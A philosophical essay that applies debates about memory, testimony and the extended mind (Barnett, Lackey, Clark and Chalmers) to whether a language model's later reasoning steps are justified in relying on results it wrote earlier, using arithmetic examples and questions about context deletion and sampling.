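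Weatherson also argues that Kim should keep the belief. Kim has settled the question and has no new evidence, so it would be irrational to reopen it, and he can't change his mind without doing so. If some attitude must be rational for him, it has to be the one he already has. Barnett replies that a rational act can depend on an irrational one. A chess player who spends far too long on an unpromising queen sacrifice may discover that it forces mate in five moves. Playing the move is then rational, even though spending so long on it was not. Similarly, Kim may have no good reason to reopen the question but still be rational to drop the belief once he has done so.

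Barnett uses Two Entries to reject the idea that memory differs from testimony because of who is to blame for bad reasoning. The idea gives the right results for Two Sources and Two Beliefs, since Clouseau's bad reasoning is not the hearer's fault, whereas Kim's is his own. It also implies that the diary owner's two beliefs are unequally justified, because she is to blame for the badly founded entry. But even though she did the original reasoning herself, nothing she is aware of as she reads favours one entry over the other, so believing one and doubting the other would be just as arbitrary as it was with Sherlock and Clouseau.

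His own explanation, the rational explanation account, starts from the reasons that convince a person. Under the principle he calls Connection, the reasons that justify a belief are the reasons for which the believer holds it. The chief's reason for believing that it was Plum is that the detective said so. The clues helped cause the chief's belief, since without them the detective would have had nothing to report, but they are not among the chief's reasons. They are still the detective's reasons, even when he isn't thinking about them.

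Remembering a friend's name works the same way. A person still believes that this is her friend's name during weeks when she doesn't think of it. When she recalls it, she keeps the belief she already had, rather than forming a new one on the evidence that she seems to remember it. A diary's owner who has forgotten everything does form a new belief, based on what she has just read. Barnett thus makes the difference between remembering and reading depend on where the believer's mind ends, which is open to dispute.

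### The three cases for a language model

To apply this to a model, suppose it reaches one result by sound reasoning and another by unsound reasoning. Its reasoning for 340 is "17 × 2 = 34, and ten times 34 is 340", which is sound. Its reasoning for 68 is "7 × 4 ends in 8, and 68 ends in 8", which is a bad argument for a true conclusion because it would support 58 or 78 just as well. As before, a later step adds the two results. These small products stand in for ones too large for the network to check in a single pass.

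For Two Sources, suppose a user pastes in the two results, without any working, from two colleagues who reasoned in the two ways just described. Neither argument is in the input, so the network's computation can't depend on which one was sound. If the network was less likely to accept "68" than "340", the cause would have to be something else, such as the order of the lines.

Barnett's argument needs adjusting here, because it is odd to tell a forward pass what it ought to do. But people choose how to train a network. They could train it to trust such lines more or to trust them less. They could not train it to trust only the well-founded ones if nothing in the input distinguishes those from the rest. If justification is supposed to guide anyone, the equal verdict looks right for the model too.

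For Two Entries, suppose the same network did both calculations, and wrote out its working, in another conversation last week. A note-keeping program saved only the results and has now put them into a new conversation. The model could open the old transcript with a search tool, but it hasn't. Here too, nothing in the input favours one result over the other. The same weights produced both lines, but this matters no more than the fact that the diary's owner wrote her own entries.

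In Two Beliefs, the language model writes out both arguments, states both results and then writes "408", all in a single run with nothing deleted. If preservativism applies, the bad argument leaves "68" unjustified, so "408" is unjustified too. If the diary model applies, the two results are equally justified, and their justification depends on whether there is adequate background support for trusting lines that the language model writes.

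### Are the reasons possessed or only available?

In the single run, both arguments are still in the text when the later step begins. The model could write "58 and 78 also end in 8", throw out "68" and multiply again. It would then have a good reason to drop one result and keep the other. So the objection that defeated the transmission view does not apply here, and an unequal verdict is at least possible.

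This doesn't show that the run remembers its results, because a good reason to drop a result can come from anyone's working, as long as the model can read it. If the user had pasted in the colleagues' arguments as well as their answers, the model could have rejected "68" for exactly the same reason, although it had never done either calculation.

The diary's owner could also find her old reasons by turning the page. Barnett still reaches the equal verdict in her case because he thinks justification depends on the reasons a person has, not on those she could easily get. For the model, the question is whether the later step already *has* the reasons in the text or could only retrieve them.

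One reason to say that a network still has its earlier steps is that it doesn't have to look them up, as a detective would in a diary. Every forward pass can draw on the whole text so far, including "7 × 4 ends in 8". *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise, 2016) describes a belief as stored if it is in no way before the subject's mind. By that standard, the working in the text may be more readily available than a stored belief, if we can say that a network has a mind.

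But a model can have access to a text without having everything in it as a reason, just as a person can have a page open and take in only the last line. The pass that writes "408" may give almost no weight to the positions that contain the bad argument. And if someone puts a hundred-page report into the prompt, the model probably doesn't yet have as reasons the considerations it could extract only by writing several more paragraphs.

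Dispositions don't seem to settle this, because a run and the diary's owner have similar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers explain the justification of stored beliefs by the believer's disposition to recall them. Asked why 17 × 4 is 68, a run would probably repeat the argument about the last digit. If someone asked the diary's owner for her reasons, she would turn the page and read them out. Barnett grants that people with different diaries would come to believe different things on reading them, but he denies that they believe different things now.

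Connection suggests asking what the later step's reliance on "68" is based on. One could replace the bad argument with a good one, such as "34 + 34 = 68", and see whether the model becomes more likely to use the result. If it does, the quality of the argument affects the model's reliance. If it doesn't, the argument may have caused the line without being a reason for relying on it, like the clues in the chief's case.

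A negative result would not settle much, however, because Kim also uses Tuesday's conclusion without thinking about the argument behind it, and on Barnett's account that argument is still his reason. A better test is to undermine the argument. If the detective learns that someone planted the crucial clue, he should become less sure about Plum, even if he wasn't thinking about the clue at the time. For the model, one could add the line "many numbers end in 8" after both results and see whether the model goes back to "68" while leaving "340" alone. If it does, its reliance on "68" was sensitive to the argument for it, which is a large part of having that argument as a reason.

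Teroni, in *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*, distinguishes justifiable judgements from justified ones. A judgement is justifiable if the person has reasons to make it, and justified only if she makes it for those reasons. The good argument in the text may make "340" justifiable for the later step. But if the later step would have used whatever number was there, that argument does not yet justify its reliance on "340", and the support must come from elsewhere.

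Weatherson's point about Kim's record also changes when the reader can see the working. A reader who has followed a stranger's argument and found a flaw in it shouldn't be much reassured that the stranger is usually right. Weatherson makes this claim only about a person's own judgements, but something like it seems plausible for other people's too. If so, whenever the later step really uses the working, the memory and testimony answers agree that "68" is about as well supported as the argument for it. They disagree when the working is missing or doesn't affect the later step.

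His worry about reopening settled questions seems less pressing for a model. Kim would have to stop what he is doing and go back over Tuesday's reasoning. A model recomputes how much weight to give each earlier position on every forward pass, so it might be somewhat sensitive to the old argument without extra computation. Writing out a proper check would still take more tokens, and a model that did this for every line would never finish.

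### When someone deletes the working

Suppose the operator shortens the text to save space, removing both arguments and keeping the results. The run continues from "340" and "68", but nothing in the remaining text shows that one of them came from a bad argument. A person in this position would have forgotten their evidence, a situation that Barnett's 2015 cases deliberately leave out.

McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, uses a case of forgotten evidence to argue against the view that memory preserves irrationality. Suppose you once took your six-year-old son's word that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. You had good reason to doubt him, but you have since forgotten where you got the idea. McGrath thinks you are rational to keep the belief, because from your present perspective it looks just like the rest of your historical knowledge. He also doubts that the belief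 is still based on the forgotten evidence, since that evidence no longer sustains it.

Teroni describes two people who believe that Dreyfus was innocent. John read it in a serious book, Mark came to believe it for some fanciful reason, and neither remembers how he formed the belief. Teroni thinks it obvious that John is better justified than Mark. No theory that bases justification only on the present can explain that difference. I find McGrath's judgement and Teroni's both hard to resist, which may mean that they answer different questions. McGrath asks what it makes sense to do now, whereas Teroni compares how well founded the two beliefs are.

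In the later paper, Barnett tentatively defends the view that how a belief was formed affects whether one should keep it. Last year, Maria came to believe that Dean Martin was Italian, for bad reasons she has since forgotten. If her only options are to keep the belief or drop it, keeping it looks better. But forming and holding beliefs takes time, so perhaps her options should include whole courses of belief from last year until now. The best of these is never to have formed the belief. Barnett compares Maria to a driver in a tunnel who is about to change lanes illegally. If the driver is going to change lanes, it is best that she also accelerate. It doesn't follow that she ought to accelerate, because she ought to stay in her lane at her present speed.

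This solution needs a reasoner who was present on both occasions. A run qualifies because it could have worked out 17 × 4 properly. A single forward pass does not, because it had no part in the earlier step and so is in the same position as the chief. Longworth makes a related point about memory. Curtains can keep their colour over time, but they cannot pass it to another pair. If believing were a series of momentary states, each would have ended before the next began, and he thinks this could support at most the transmission view.

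Even for a whole run, the effect of the deletion depends on how the operator does it. If the network processes the shortened text from the beginning, the vectors it computes for "68" will be the same as if no argument had preceded it. The run is then in the same position as the diary's owner in Two Entries. But the operator could remove only the cached vectors for the deleted words and keep the old ones for "68". The network computed those while the bad argument was still in the text, so they may contain some information about how it got the number.

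## Otto's notebook and the boundary of the reasoner

Barnett's detective learns from his diary that Plum did it, because he has forgotten the case and the diary is outside his mind. Some philosophers think a written record can be part of a mind. If so, looking something up can be a way of remembering it, and a later step's reading of "340" might count as remembering too.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address there and sets off too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. They think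 information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding what someone does, and the address in the notebook has that role for Otto.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark discusses an alternative description he calls the "Otto 2-step", in which Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. Clark replies that one could equally say Inga believes her memory holds the address, consults it, and then forms a belief about the museum. Nobody explains Inga's walk like this, because she uses her memory without needing any beliefs about it. Clark thinks Otto uses his notebook just as unthinkingly. Burge made a similar point about the mathematician, who relies on memory without reasoning about it.

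Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook lists 51st Street. On their view, the twins have different beliefs even though their brains are the same. Two copies of a network with the same weights can differ in this way too, if one has "340" in its context and the other has "350".

### Does reasoning text meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that set Otto's notebook apart from most notebooks, which are not part of anyone's mind. It is constantly available and he rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past.

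Reasoning text is more constantly available than Otto's notebook, which he can't read in the shower, for example. Every forward pass can draw on the whole text, unless it has outgrown the context window (the most text the model can take in at once) or an operator has cut it. But a model can have information available without consulting it. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, a store of facts divided into pages, with an index. When the facts were random strings, the model usually followed the index and found the right fact. When they were encyclopedia facts of a kind that appeared in its training data, it often tried to answer from what it already knew. With 200 such facts and a two-level index, it was right only 27% of the time, and in most trials it never opened a page of facts.

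Mainen's model had to request each page, whereas a forward pass receives the reasoning text automatically. Still, the experiment suggests that how much a model uses a record may depend on what it could produce without one. A network that can multiply 17 by 20 in a single pass may make little use of the written "340".

In the experiments in *Memory in the Loop*, agents saved up to 17 items in a very fast store but read from it only once per run. The paper concludes that speed makes a store eligible to be part of an agent's memory, but the surrounding program determines whether the agent consults and trusts it. With reasoning text, the program that runs the model supplies the text on every pass, but the weights determine how much each pass uses it.

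The condition about easy access holds for a three-line sum but is doubtful for long texts. *Memory in the Loop* notes that models often miss facts in the middle of a long context, and *Planning with Transformers* (2026) warns that a model may fail to use what it needs for a decision even after writing it all down. Clark and Chalmers allow for slow or narrow connections. In their example, Lucy's memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, but she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve the information. They would be more reluctant to say so if retrieval were a struggle and often failed. Within a single run, then, a line from a moment ago might count as something the model remembers, while one from 80 pages back might only be on record.

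Automatic endorsement, as Clark restates it, means that Otto doesn't usually scrutinize an entry as he would another person's opinion. Models often build on an earlier line without checking it, and sometimes they go back and correct it, as people do with their memories. But a model may accept "17 × 20 = 340" just as readily when a user writes it. If ready acceptance were enough to make a line part of the model's memory, the user's message would be part of it too.

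Requiring past endorsement would exclude the user's line. But Clark and Chalmers call this condition arguable, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and they leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook. The condition also needs rewording for a model, or it will depend on whether models are conscious. A weaker version would require that the line is there because the run's own earlier computation favoured it. The line "17 × 20 = 340" would normally pass. Under this version, a line's origin matters even when the present text is the same, which is the issue Kelly's pair of reasoners raised.

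### Objections to the extended mind

Chalmers now thinks the strongest objection is that a mind consists of what happens between perception and action, so Otto's notebook is outside his mind because he has to look at it. Clark and Chalmers replied in 1998 that, for the system made up of Otto and his notebook, reading an entry is more like information moving inside a brain. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers admits that this was a stretch, since Otto plainly sees the page.

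He contrasts Otto with Clark's example of Diva. Brain damage has left Diva unable to do simple division, and an external silicon circuit connected to her brain restores that ability. Leading critics of the extended mind accept that this circuit is part of her thinking, presumably because she doesn't have to perceive it. Chalmers would answer the objection by giving up the boundary. Beliefs matter because they explain what people do, and Otto's entry explains his walk much as Inga's memory explains hers.

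A language model seems to resemble both cases. The token "340" leaves the network as output and comes back through the same input channel as a user's message. If a model that handles only text has anything like action and perception, they occur here, so the written number resembles Otto's notebook. But later passes also use the cached vectors, which are more like Diva's circuit because they never leave as output and return as input. Someone who accepts the boundary of perception and action could say that the run remembers through its cache and reads its text. It would then be hard to say how a later step got the number, since the step may use the cache and the text at once.

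Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of the main critics, object that marks on paper have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that people can think by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, and the meaning of the overlap is conventional too. The objection also doesn't separate a model's text from its network very well. The text gets its meaning from how people use words and numerals, but the network learned its internal states from people's text, so the meaning of those states may be just as derivative.

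Adams and Aizawa also point out that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best. Clark answers that a notebook entry need only guide reasoning and behaviour as a stored belief does. Mainen is willing to count an indexed file system as part of a model's cognition, but thinks context windows differ too much from human working memory for that comparison to be convincing. *Memory in the Loop* accepts these differences and uses "working memory" only to name a role in the system. That role seems more important for justification, which depends on whether the text keeps a conclusion available along with whatever supported it, and not on whether the model recalls the middle of a list as well as the ends.

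Critics also object that being closely connected to something doesn't make it part of you. Chalmers replies that he and Clark never argued from connection alone. They relied on the parity principle, which holds that a process that would count as cognitive in the head should also count as cognitive outside it. This answers the objection, but critics can still deny that looking things up would count as remembering, even if it happened in the head.

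Kim Sterelny objects that notebooks are in a public space where other people can interfere with them, so we guard against error in what we perceive more than in what we recall. Clark turns this into a test. The less a system guards against deception in a channel, the more that channel works like an internal one. If Otto came to suspect forgery and started checking his entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

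An experimenter could apply Clark's test to a model by comparing how often it checks its own earlier lines with how often it checks a user's. But if developers trained a model to recheck every line before using it, the model would, by this test, have less memory than a careless one. A mathematician's lemma is still her own when she rechecks it before relying on it. How often a reasoner checks a line may therefore show how cautious it is, but not whether the line is part of the reasoner.

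### Otto's reasons

Barnett changes the story so that Otto's grounds matter. On Monday, Otto learns the museum's address from a trusted source and writes down both the address and who told him. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday, in Manhattan, he looks up the address but not the source.

Barnett doubts that the notebook works enough like memory for Otto to have a belief about the museum on Tuesday, but he asks what would follow if Otto did. Otto's reason for the belief would have to be that the trusted source told him, since he hasn't looked in the notebook on Tuesday and it is implausible that he believes it for no reason. Looking up the address on Wednesday presumably doesn't change this reason, just as recalling an address doesn't change Inga's reasons for believing it. So if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, he is remembering, and his justification depends on the grounds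 he had when he wrote the entry. Otherwise, he forms a new belief on Wednesday from what he reads in the notebook, and he is in the same position as the detective with his diary.

Whether Otto's mind includes the notebook matters if his source was unreliable and he had no good reason to trust it. If the notebook is part of his mind, his belief on Wednesday is as badly founded as it was on Monday. If it isn't, his belief may well be justified, because the notebook is usually right and he has no reason to doubt this entry.

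By the same reasoning, if a run includes its text, its reason for relying on "340" is whatever supported that number when the run wrote it. If the run wrote "17 × 2 = 34, and ten times 34 is 340", that reason is in the text, as the name of Otto's source is in his notebook. But if it wrote only "17 × 20 = 340", the reason was in a computation that the text doesn't record, as though Otto had written down the address but not who told him. Some trace of that reason may survive in the cached vectors. If none does, the run has lost its evidence, and McGrath and Teroni's disagreement about people who have forgotten their evidence applies to the run too.

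### Shrinking the mind

One can also move the boundary inwards. According to Barnett, Descartes thought that most memories are folds in the brain, which puts them outside the immaterial mind. On this view, the mind recalls something by making the pineal gland direct "animal spirits" through the folds. This makes the gland wiggle, and a memory appears in the mind. Only some purely intellectual memories are in the mind itself.

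The American philosopher John Pollock rejected Descartes's immaterial mind but limited a person's reasons in a similar way. People can think of only about seven things at once, so nobody has the whole of a long proof in mind. Pollock concluded that when someone finishes a long argument, her reasons include only what she is thinking at that moment. On his view, these may be the last few lemmas, and her only reason for accepting them is that she seems to remember them, which makes recalling a conclusion like reading it in a diary.

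Barnett objects, as he did with the example of the friend's name, that people keep their reasons for a belief, such as a long-held philosophical view, while their attention is elsewhere. Clark calls the restriction to present conscious thought consistent but unattractive. He raises a similar worry about Keith Butler's suggestion that the notebook is outside the mind because the brain always has final control over what Otto does. If only the frontal lobes have that control, the same argument would exclude the rest of the brain from the mind.

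These objections have less force if the reasoner is a single forward pass. Inga still exists while she is thinking about dinner and would give the museum's correct address if asked, so it is odd to say that she has no belief about the museum during that time. A forward pass exists only during its own computation, so it has no beliefs to lose at other times. It does have something like long-term memory in the weights, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and this may include the fact that 17 × 2 is 34. But if the pass is the whole reasoner, the "340" in the text comes from outside it.

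Pollock's view and the forward-pass view also differ over who wrote the diary. For Pollock, the same person had the earlier thought, even if it is no longer among her reasons. If each forward pass is a separate reasoner, a different reasoner wrote "340". This difference doesn't affect justification on Barnett's account of testimony, because he treats an entry by one's former self like a statement by a stranger.

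### Whose line is "340"?

The answer also depends on what happens after the run writes the line, because operators may move the conversation to another machine or hand it to a different model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates for the LLM interlocutor, including a particular piece of hardware, a "virtual instance" (one model running on whatever hardware is available), and the thread of the conversation. The table adds the single forward pass and shows, for each candidate, whose line "340" would be for the step that writes "408".

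| The reasoner | Nothing changes | The conversation moves to another machine | A different model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | another's | another's | another's |
| The hardware | its own | another's | another's |
| The virtual instance | its own | its own | another's |
| The thread | its own | its own | its own |

The hardware looks like the worst candidate for the reasoner. If the reasoner were the hardware, an operator could turn memory into testimony partway through a calculation by moving the work to another data centre, without changing what the network computes. Chalmers rejects this candidate because operators routinely share and move conversations in this way. Birch uses much the same fact to argue against a lasting subject, since one exchange may run in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. He compares this to one doctor taking over from another and reading the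 notes.

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street reply, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, that a second doctor with exactly the first doctor's memories and dispositions would presumably be psychologically continuous with the first. Two copies of the same model are alike in this way, but the reply works less well when a different model takes over. Keeling and Street therefore also suggest that the mind belongs to the conversation itself, which could continue after the change.

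The thread view makes the text most clearly a kind of memory, and Chalmers speaks of "memory threads". But the thread also contains the user's messages. If the user wrote "17 × 20 = 340", the thread preserves the fact that the user said so, as Inga can remember what a friend told her. Her memory of the conversation doesn't make the friend's conclusion her own. So even on this view, the model's results must differ from the user's statements in some way other than being in the thread.

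### Does naming the reasoner settle the question?

If each forward pass is a separate reasoner, the later step can't remember "340". It has to accept the number from another source, work it out again, or do without it. Philosophers would still disagree, within the theory of testimony, about whether the source's reasons can support the later step.

If the run is the reasoner, the text can be its memory, but having written the text isn't enough to make it so. People also read things they wrote themselves and have completely forgotten, as Otto might if he found a long-lost diary. To count as memory, the text has to be used by later steps the way Otto uses his notebook.

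The condition of automatic endorsement also threatens to make the answer circular. Suppose a model accepts everything in its text without question. This acceptance helps to make the text part of the model's memory, and if the text is memory, the model needs no evidence that it is reliable. The model's gullibility would then seem to entitle it to trust the text. Preservativism limits this problem, because a remembered belief is only as well supported as it was when it was formed. A gullible model might be entitled to rely on "340" without evidence that its text is reliable, but the number would have only the support that the earlier computation gave it.

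Barnett thinks whether a belief is justified depends on what the believer's reasons are, and therefore on facts about the mind. But he doesn't think we must settle those facts first. If our theory of the mind and our theory of justification together imply the wrong verdict about a case, we can revise either. So judgements about justification can help us decide where a reasoner ends.

A successful proof is weak evidence for a single reasoner. Suppose a model writes a correct fifty-line proof in one run. It seems right to say that something proved the theorem, and no single forward pass did. But fifty mathematicians could also prove it if each added a line and trusted the lines before it, and nobody would conclude that they shared one mind.

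Mistakes may be better evidence. If the run carelessly writes "17 × 20 = 350" and then "418", it is natural to say that it should have multiplied properly. If a user supplied "350", the most one could say is that the model should have checked it. Criticising the *final answer* because the multiplication was careless makes most sense if the same reasoner did both. Someone who thinks the reasoner is a single forward pass can divide the criticism, blaming one pass for multiplying badly and a later one for trusting the result. One could divide the mathematician's morning and afternoon in the same way, but in her case we have plenty of other reasons to think that she is one person.

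In a model's case, it would be circular to use the criticism to draw the boundary and then use the boundary to defend the criticism, so the boundary needs some independent support. Training may provide a little. When developers reward a model for a correct final answer, the adjustment affects both how it multiplies and how it uses the result, so they are holding the whole run to a standard. However, this doesn't prove that the run is a single reasoner, since a coach can train four separate runners by their relay team's finishing time.

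## A teacher who does not believe her lesson, and tokens chosen by chance

If "340" reaches the later step as testimony, it matters what kind of speaker wrote it. A forward pass may not believe anything, and many philosophers have thought that a hearer can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, put the underlying idea as "I can't give you what I don't have." Many of the same philosophers also accept the converse, that if the speaker knows something, a hearer who believes her and has no reason for doubt will know it too. Jennifer Lackey has argued against both claims.

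### Stella's lesson

Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian. She believes in creationism on faith and thinks evolutionary theory is false. But she admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. So she prepares careful notes from reliable library books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. It is hard to deny that they now know this, but Stella doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it.

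Simpler examples are easier to dismiss. Suppose a man with laryngitis has his eight-year-old son Ian phone the internet company, and Ian repeats the instructions aloud without understanding them. The father can now fix his router, but one can say that Ian only passed on hearsay, as an answering machine would, and didn't testify. Stella, by contrast, understands her lesson and presents it as someone qualified to teach it.

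Barnett objects to the transmission view because it treats speakers differently even when the hearer can't tell them apart, but sets Stella aside as an exotic case. Stella's case is less exotic as a model for reasoning text. If Lackey is right, a source can be worth relying on whatever it believes, so reasoning text could be worth relying on even while people dispute whether its source has beliefs at all.

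Paul Faulkner, a British philosopher, replies that someone earlier in the chain did know about *Homo erectus*, such as the biologists whose work Stella read, and that the children get their knowledge from them. Carter and Nickel therefore describe a case in which nobody earlier in the chain knows. Three religious physicists set out to show that a certain particle can't be observed. One of them observes it, the other two repeat the experiment as referees, and *Nature* publishes the paper. None of the three believes the result, because it contradicts a religious doctrine they hold. Stella doesn't believe it either, but she teaches it in a high-school physics class. If her students know that the particle exists, they are the first people in the chain who do. Burge once held that someone in the chain must know, but Carter and Nickel report that by 2013 he had accepted that cases like this refute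 the claim.

Faulkner's reply works quite well for "340", because many people know that 17 × 20 is 340 and some of them wrote text that the network learned from. But a model may multiply two six-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. If a user can learn the product from the model's line, then either the model knew it or people can learn something from a writer who doesn't know it.

Lackey also describes a speaker who believes what she says but isn't justified in believing it. Persia's eye doctor tells her that his drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, the doctor's warning defeats Persia's justification, so she doesn't know that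 there was a badger. Fred has good reason to trust Persia and has never heard about the drops, so the warning doesn't defeat his justification, and he does know.

Lackey challenges the converse claim with the case of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Lackey argues that Quinn still doesn't know it, because he would have believed Kevin even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking. A later step that would add 68 to any number in the right place, however absurd, is a lot like Quinn, because it relies on the earlier step blindly even if that step multiplied correctly.

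### Can a belief improve in storage?

Philosophers often support the first claim by comparing testimony with memory. If people can know from memory only what they knew before, it seems natural that hearers can know from testimony only what the speaker knew. Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argues that the claim about memory is also false.

In one of Lackey's cases, college friends persuade Nora that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, an atheist and an excellent source, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. She is caught off guard and believes him, although her opinion of atheists is a defeater, a reason for her to doubt what he says. Years later she has forgotten that opinion but still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey thinks that Nora now knows it, though she has learned nothing new.

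In another case, Arthur's aunt tells him, correctly, that the mayor takes bribes. The local media cover this up and deny it everywhere, but Arthur never follows the news. Lackey thinks he doesn't know about the bribes yet, because he would have had reason for doubt if he had followed the news as he should. Later the cover-up becomes common knowledge, and Arthur misses that too. Lackey thinks he now knows about the bribes, because the evidence he should have seen no longer counts against his belief.

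Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, replies that a forgotten defeater can still defeat a belief, just as forgotten evidence can still support one. For example, he knows that Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theater, although he no longer remembers who taught him. He compares Arthur to a man who dodges the sales tax on a car and is still at fault for how he bought it, even if the state repeals the tax two months later.

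Senor's other reply seems stronger, because it works even if Lackey is right about Nora and Arthur. Perception gives prima facie justification, which is enough to justify a belief unless something defeats it. Nora already had this justification when Calvin spoke to her, and forgetting her prejudice only removed what had defeated it. To show that memory creates justification, Lackey would need an example of a belief that lacked even prima facie justification at first and gained it by being stored. She defended her position the same year in *Why memory really is a generative epistemic source* (2007).

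A model could be in Nora's position. Suppose the prompt wrongly warns that the model's multiplication is faulty, the model writes "17 × 20 = 340" anyway, and the operator later deletes the warning to save space. If Lackey is right about Nora, later steps may now be justified in relying on "340", but if Senor's first reply is right, the deleted warning still counts against doing so. On either view, the number's support comes from the original calculation.

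But if the network had barely favoured "340", deleting the signs of its uncertainty would not make the number any better supported.

### What must the speaker supply?

On the transmission view, the speaker must pass her own justification on to the hearer. An earlier step could do this only if a forward pass, or the run it belongs to, can have justification. Perhaps it is enough that the step computed the product soundly and that the system goes on to treat the result as true.

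The view also has trouble when two speakers' evidence conflicts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole a restaurant's curry, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this. But if you had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict and would no longer support the claim that there was only one thief. Similarly, two runs of a model might reach the same answer by incompatible arguments and pass on only the answer.

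Lackey thinks hearers learn from speakers' statements. *Learning from Words*, Philosophy Now's review of her 2008 book of that name, contrasts her position with the more common view that hearers learn from speakers' beliefs, which words only express. For Lackey, the children can learn from Stella because her words are a reliable guide to the truth.

Lackey's case of Bertha shows how little the speaker's beliefs may matter on this view. A brain lesion makes Bertha lie consistently about wild animals, so that she says "horse" when she sees a deer. A surgeon can't remove the lesion, so he secretly adds another, which makes her mistake a deer for a horse. Now when she sees a deer, she lies about the horse she thinks she sees and says "deer". Her reports about animals are nearly always true even though her beliefs about them are nearly always false, so people can learn about animals from what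 she says.

An earlier step can meet this condition without believing anything, provided that lines like "17 × 20 = 340" are reliably true when the model writes them. Lackey also requires the hearer to have some positive reason to trust the speaker, and it is less clear that a later step can meet this requirement. She imagines someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but no reason to believe it either. A later step is better placed than the finder if training has adjusted its reliance on such lines to how often they are right, though it is much less clear that this counts as having a reason.

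The line may not be testimony at all if nobody meant to tell the later step anything. Lackey distinguishes a speaker's testimony, which requires an intention to convey information, from a hearer's testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying information. The second definition might cover reasoning text, but only if writing a token counts as an act of communication.

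The assurance view requires much more of the speaker. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* proposes a modified version, in which telling is still not a way of giving evidence, but listeners may use evidence to interpret what a speaker is doing. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Edward Hinchman treats telling as an invitation that the hearer must recognise as such.

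A single forward pass can't give an assurance in this sense, because it lasts for one token and nobody can hold it to anything afterwards. A whole run can go back and correct a line it wrote, which is part of taking responsibility. But if the run is a single reasoner, it would be giving the assurance to itself, and it is hard to see what that would add. The company that offers the model may be answerable to users for "408", but it hasn't assured the later step that 17 × 20 is 340.

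So if Moran is right about testimony, later steps probably don't receive any from earlier ones, but this may matter less than it seems. Lackey objects to the assurance view with the case of Evelyn, an eavesdropper who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, but if she judges what people say as well as you do and knows as much about your friend, her belief seems just as well supported as yours. Likewise, a later step might be able to rely on the earlier text just as well without an assurance.

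### Drawing "320"

Suppose that after "17 × 20 =" the network gives "340" a probability of 0.6 and "320" a probability of 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, since a current model would be almost certain of such an easy product. Sampling picks "320". The model then writes "17 × 4 = 68" and adds 320 and 68 to get 388. The later steps may all be correct given "320". The text would be the same if the network had given "320" a probability of 0.99, because the written token doesn't record how likely it was.

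The earlier step gave "340" a higher probability than "320", but the sampler used a random number and picked "320", so "320" doesn't seem to express anything the step held true. Stella also says something she doesn't believe, but she chooses her words to fit her notes, and her notes fit the evidence. *Conspiracies and Lyes* (Faulkner, 1998) calls speakers artless when they believe what they intend to communicate and artful when they don't, as with liars and most jokers. The earlier step seems to be neither, and its "320" is closer to a slip of the tongue, because the step favoured a different number and had no purpose that "320" would serve.

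One could instead interpret the 60/40 split at that step as a degree of confidence in each answer, which a single token expresses poorly. A forecaster would be in a similar position if she thought rain was 60% likely but could say only "rain" or "dry", and chose between them at random with a 60% chance of saying "rain". She would have a view about the weather, but nobody could learn it from a single forecast.

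This reading has limits because the network assigns probabilities to tokens, and these can be split for reasons unrelated to truth. A network might give "so" and "therefore" equal probability without any doubt about the argument. Treating the split as doubt is more reasonable when the tokens are different answers to a sum.

It also matters whether the step includes the draw. Operators can change the odds with a setting called temperature, which turns each probability $p_i$ into

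$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as they are. At $T = 0.5$ the chance of "340" rises from 0.6 to $0.36/(0.36 + 0.16)$, or about 0.69, although the network has computed the same thing. If the earlier step is only the forward pass, it finished before the sampler selected "320". If the step includes the sampler, as in Levy and colleagues' recursion, it produced "320", but by chance. Neither description makes the token a sincere statement that 17 × 20 is 320.

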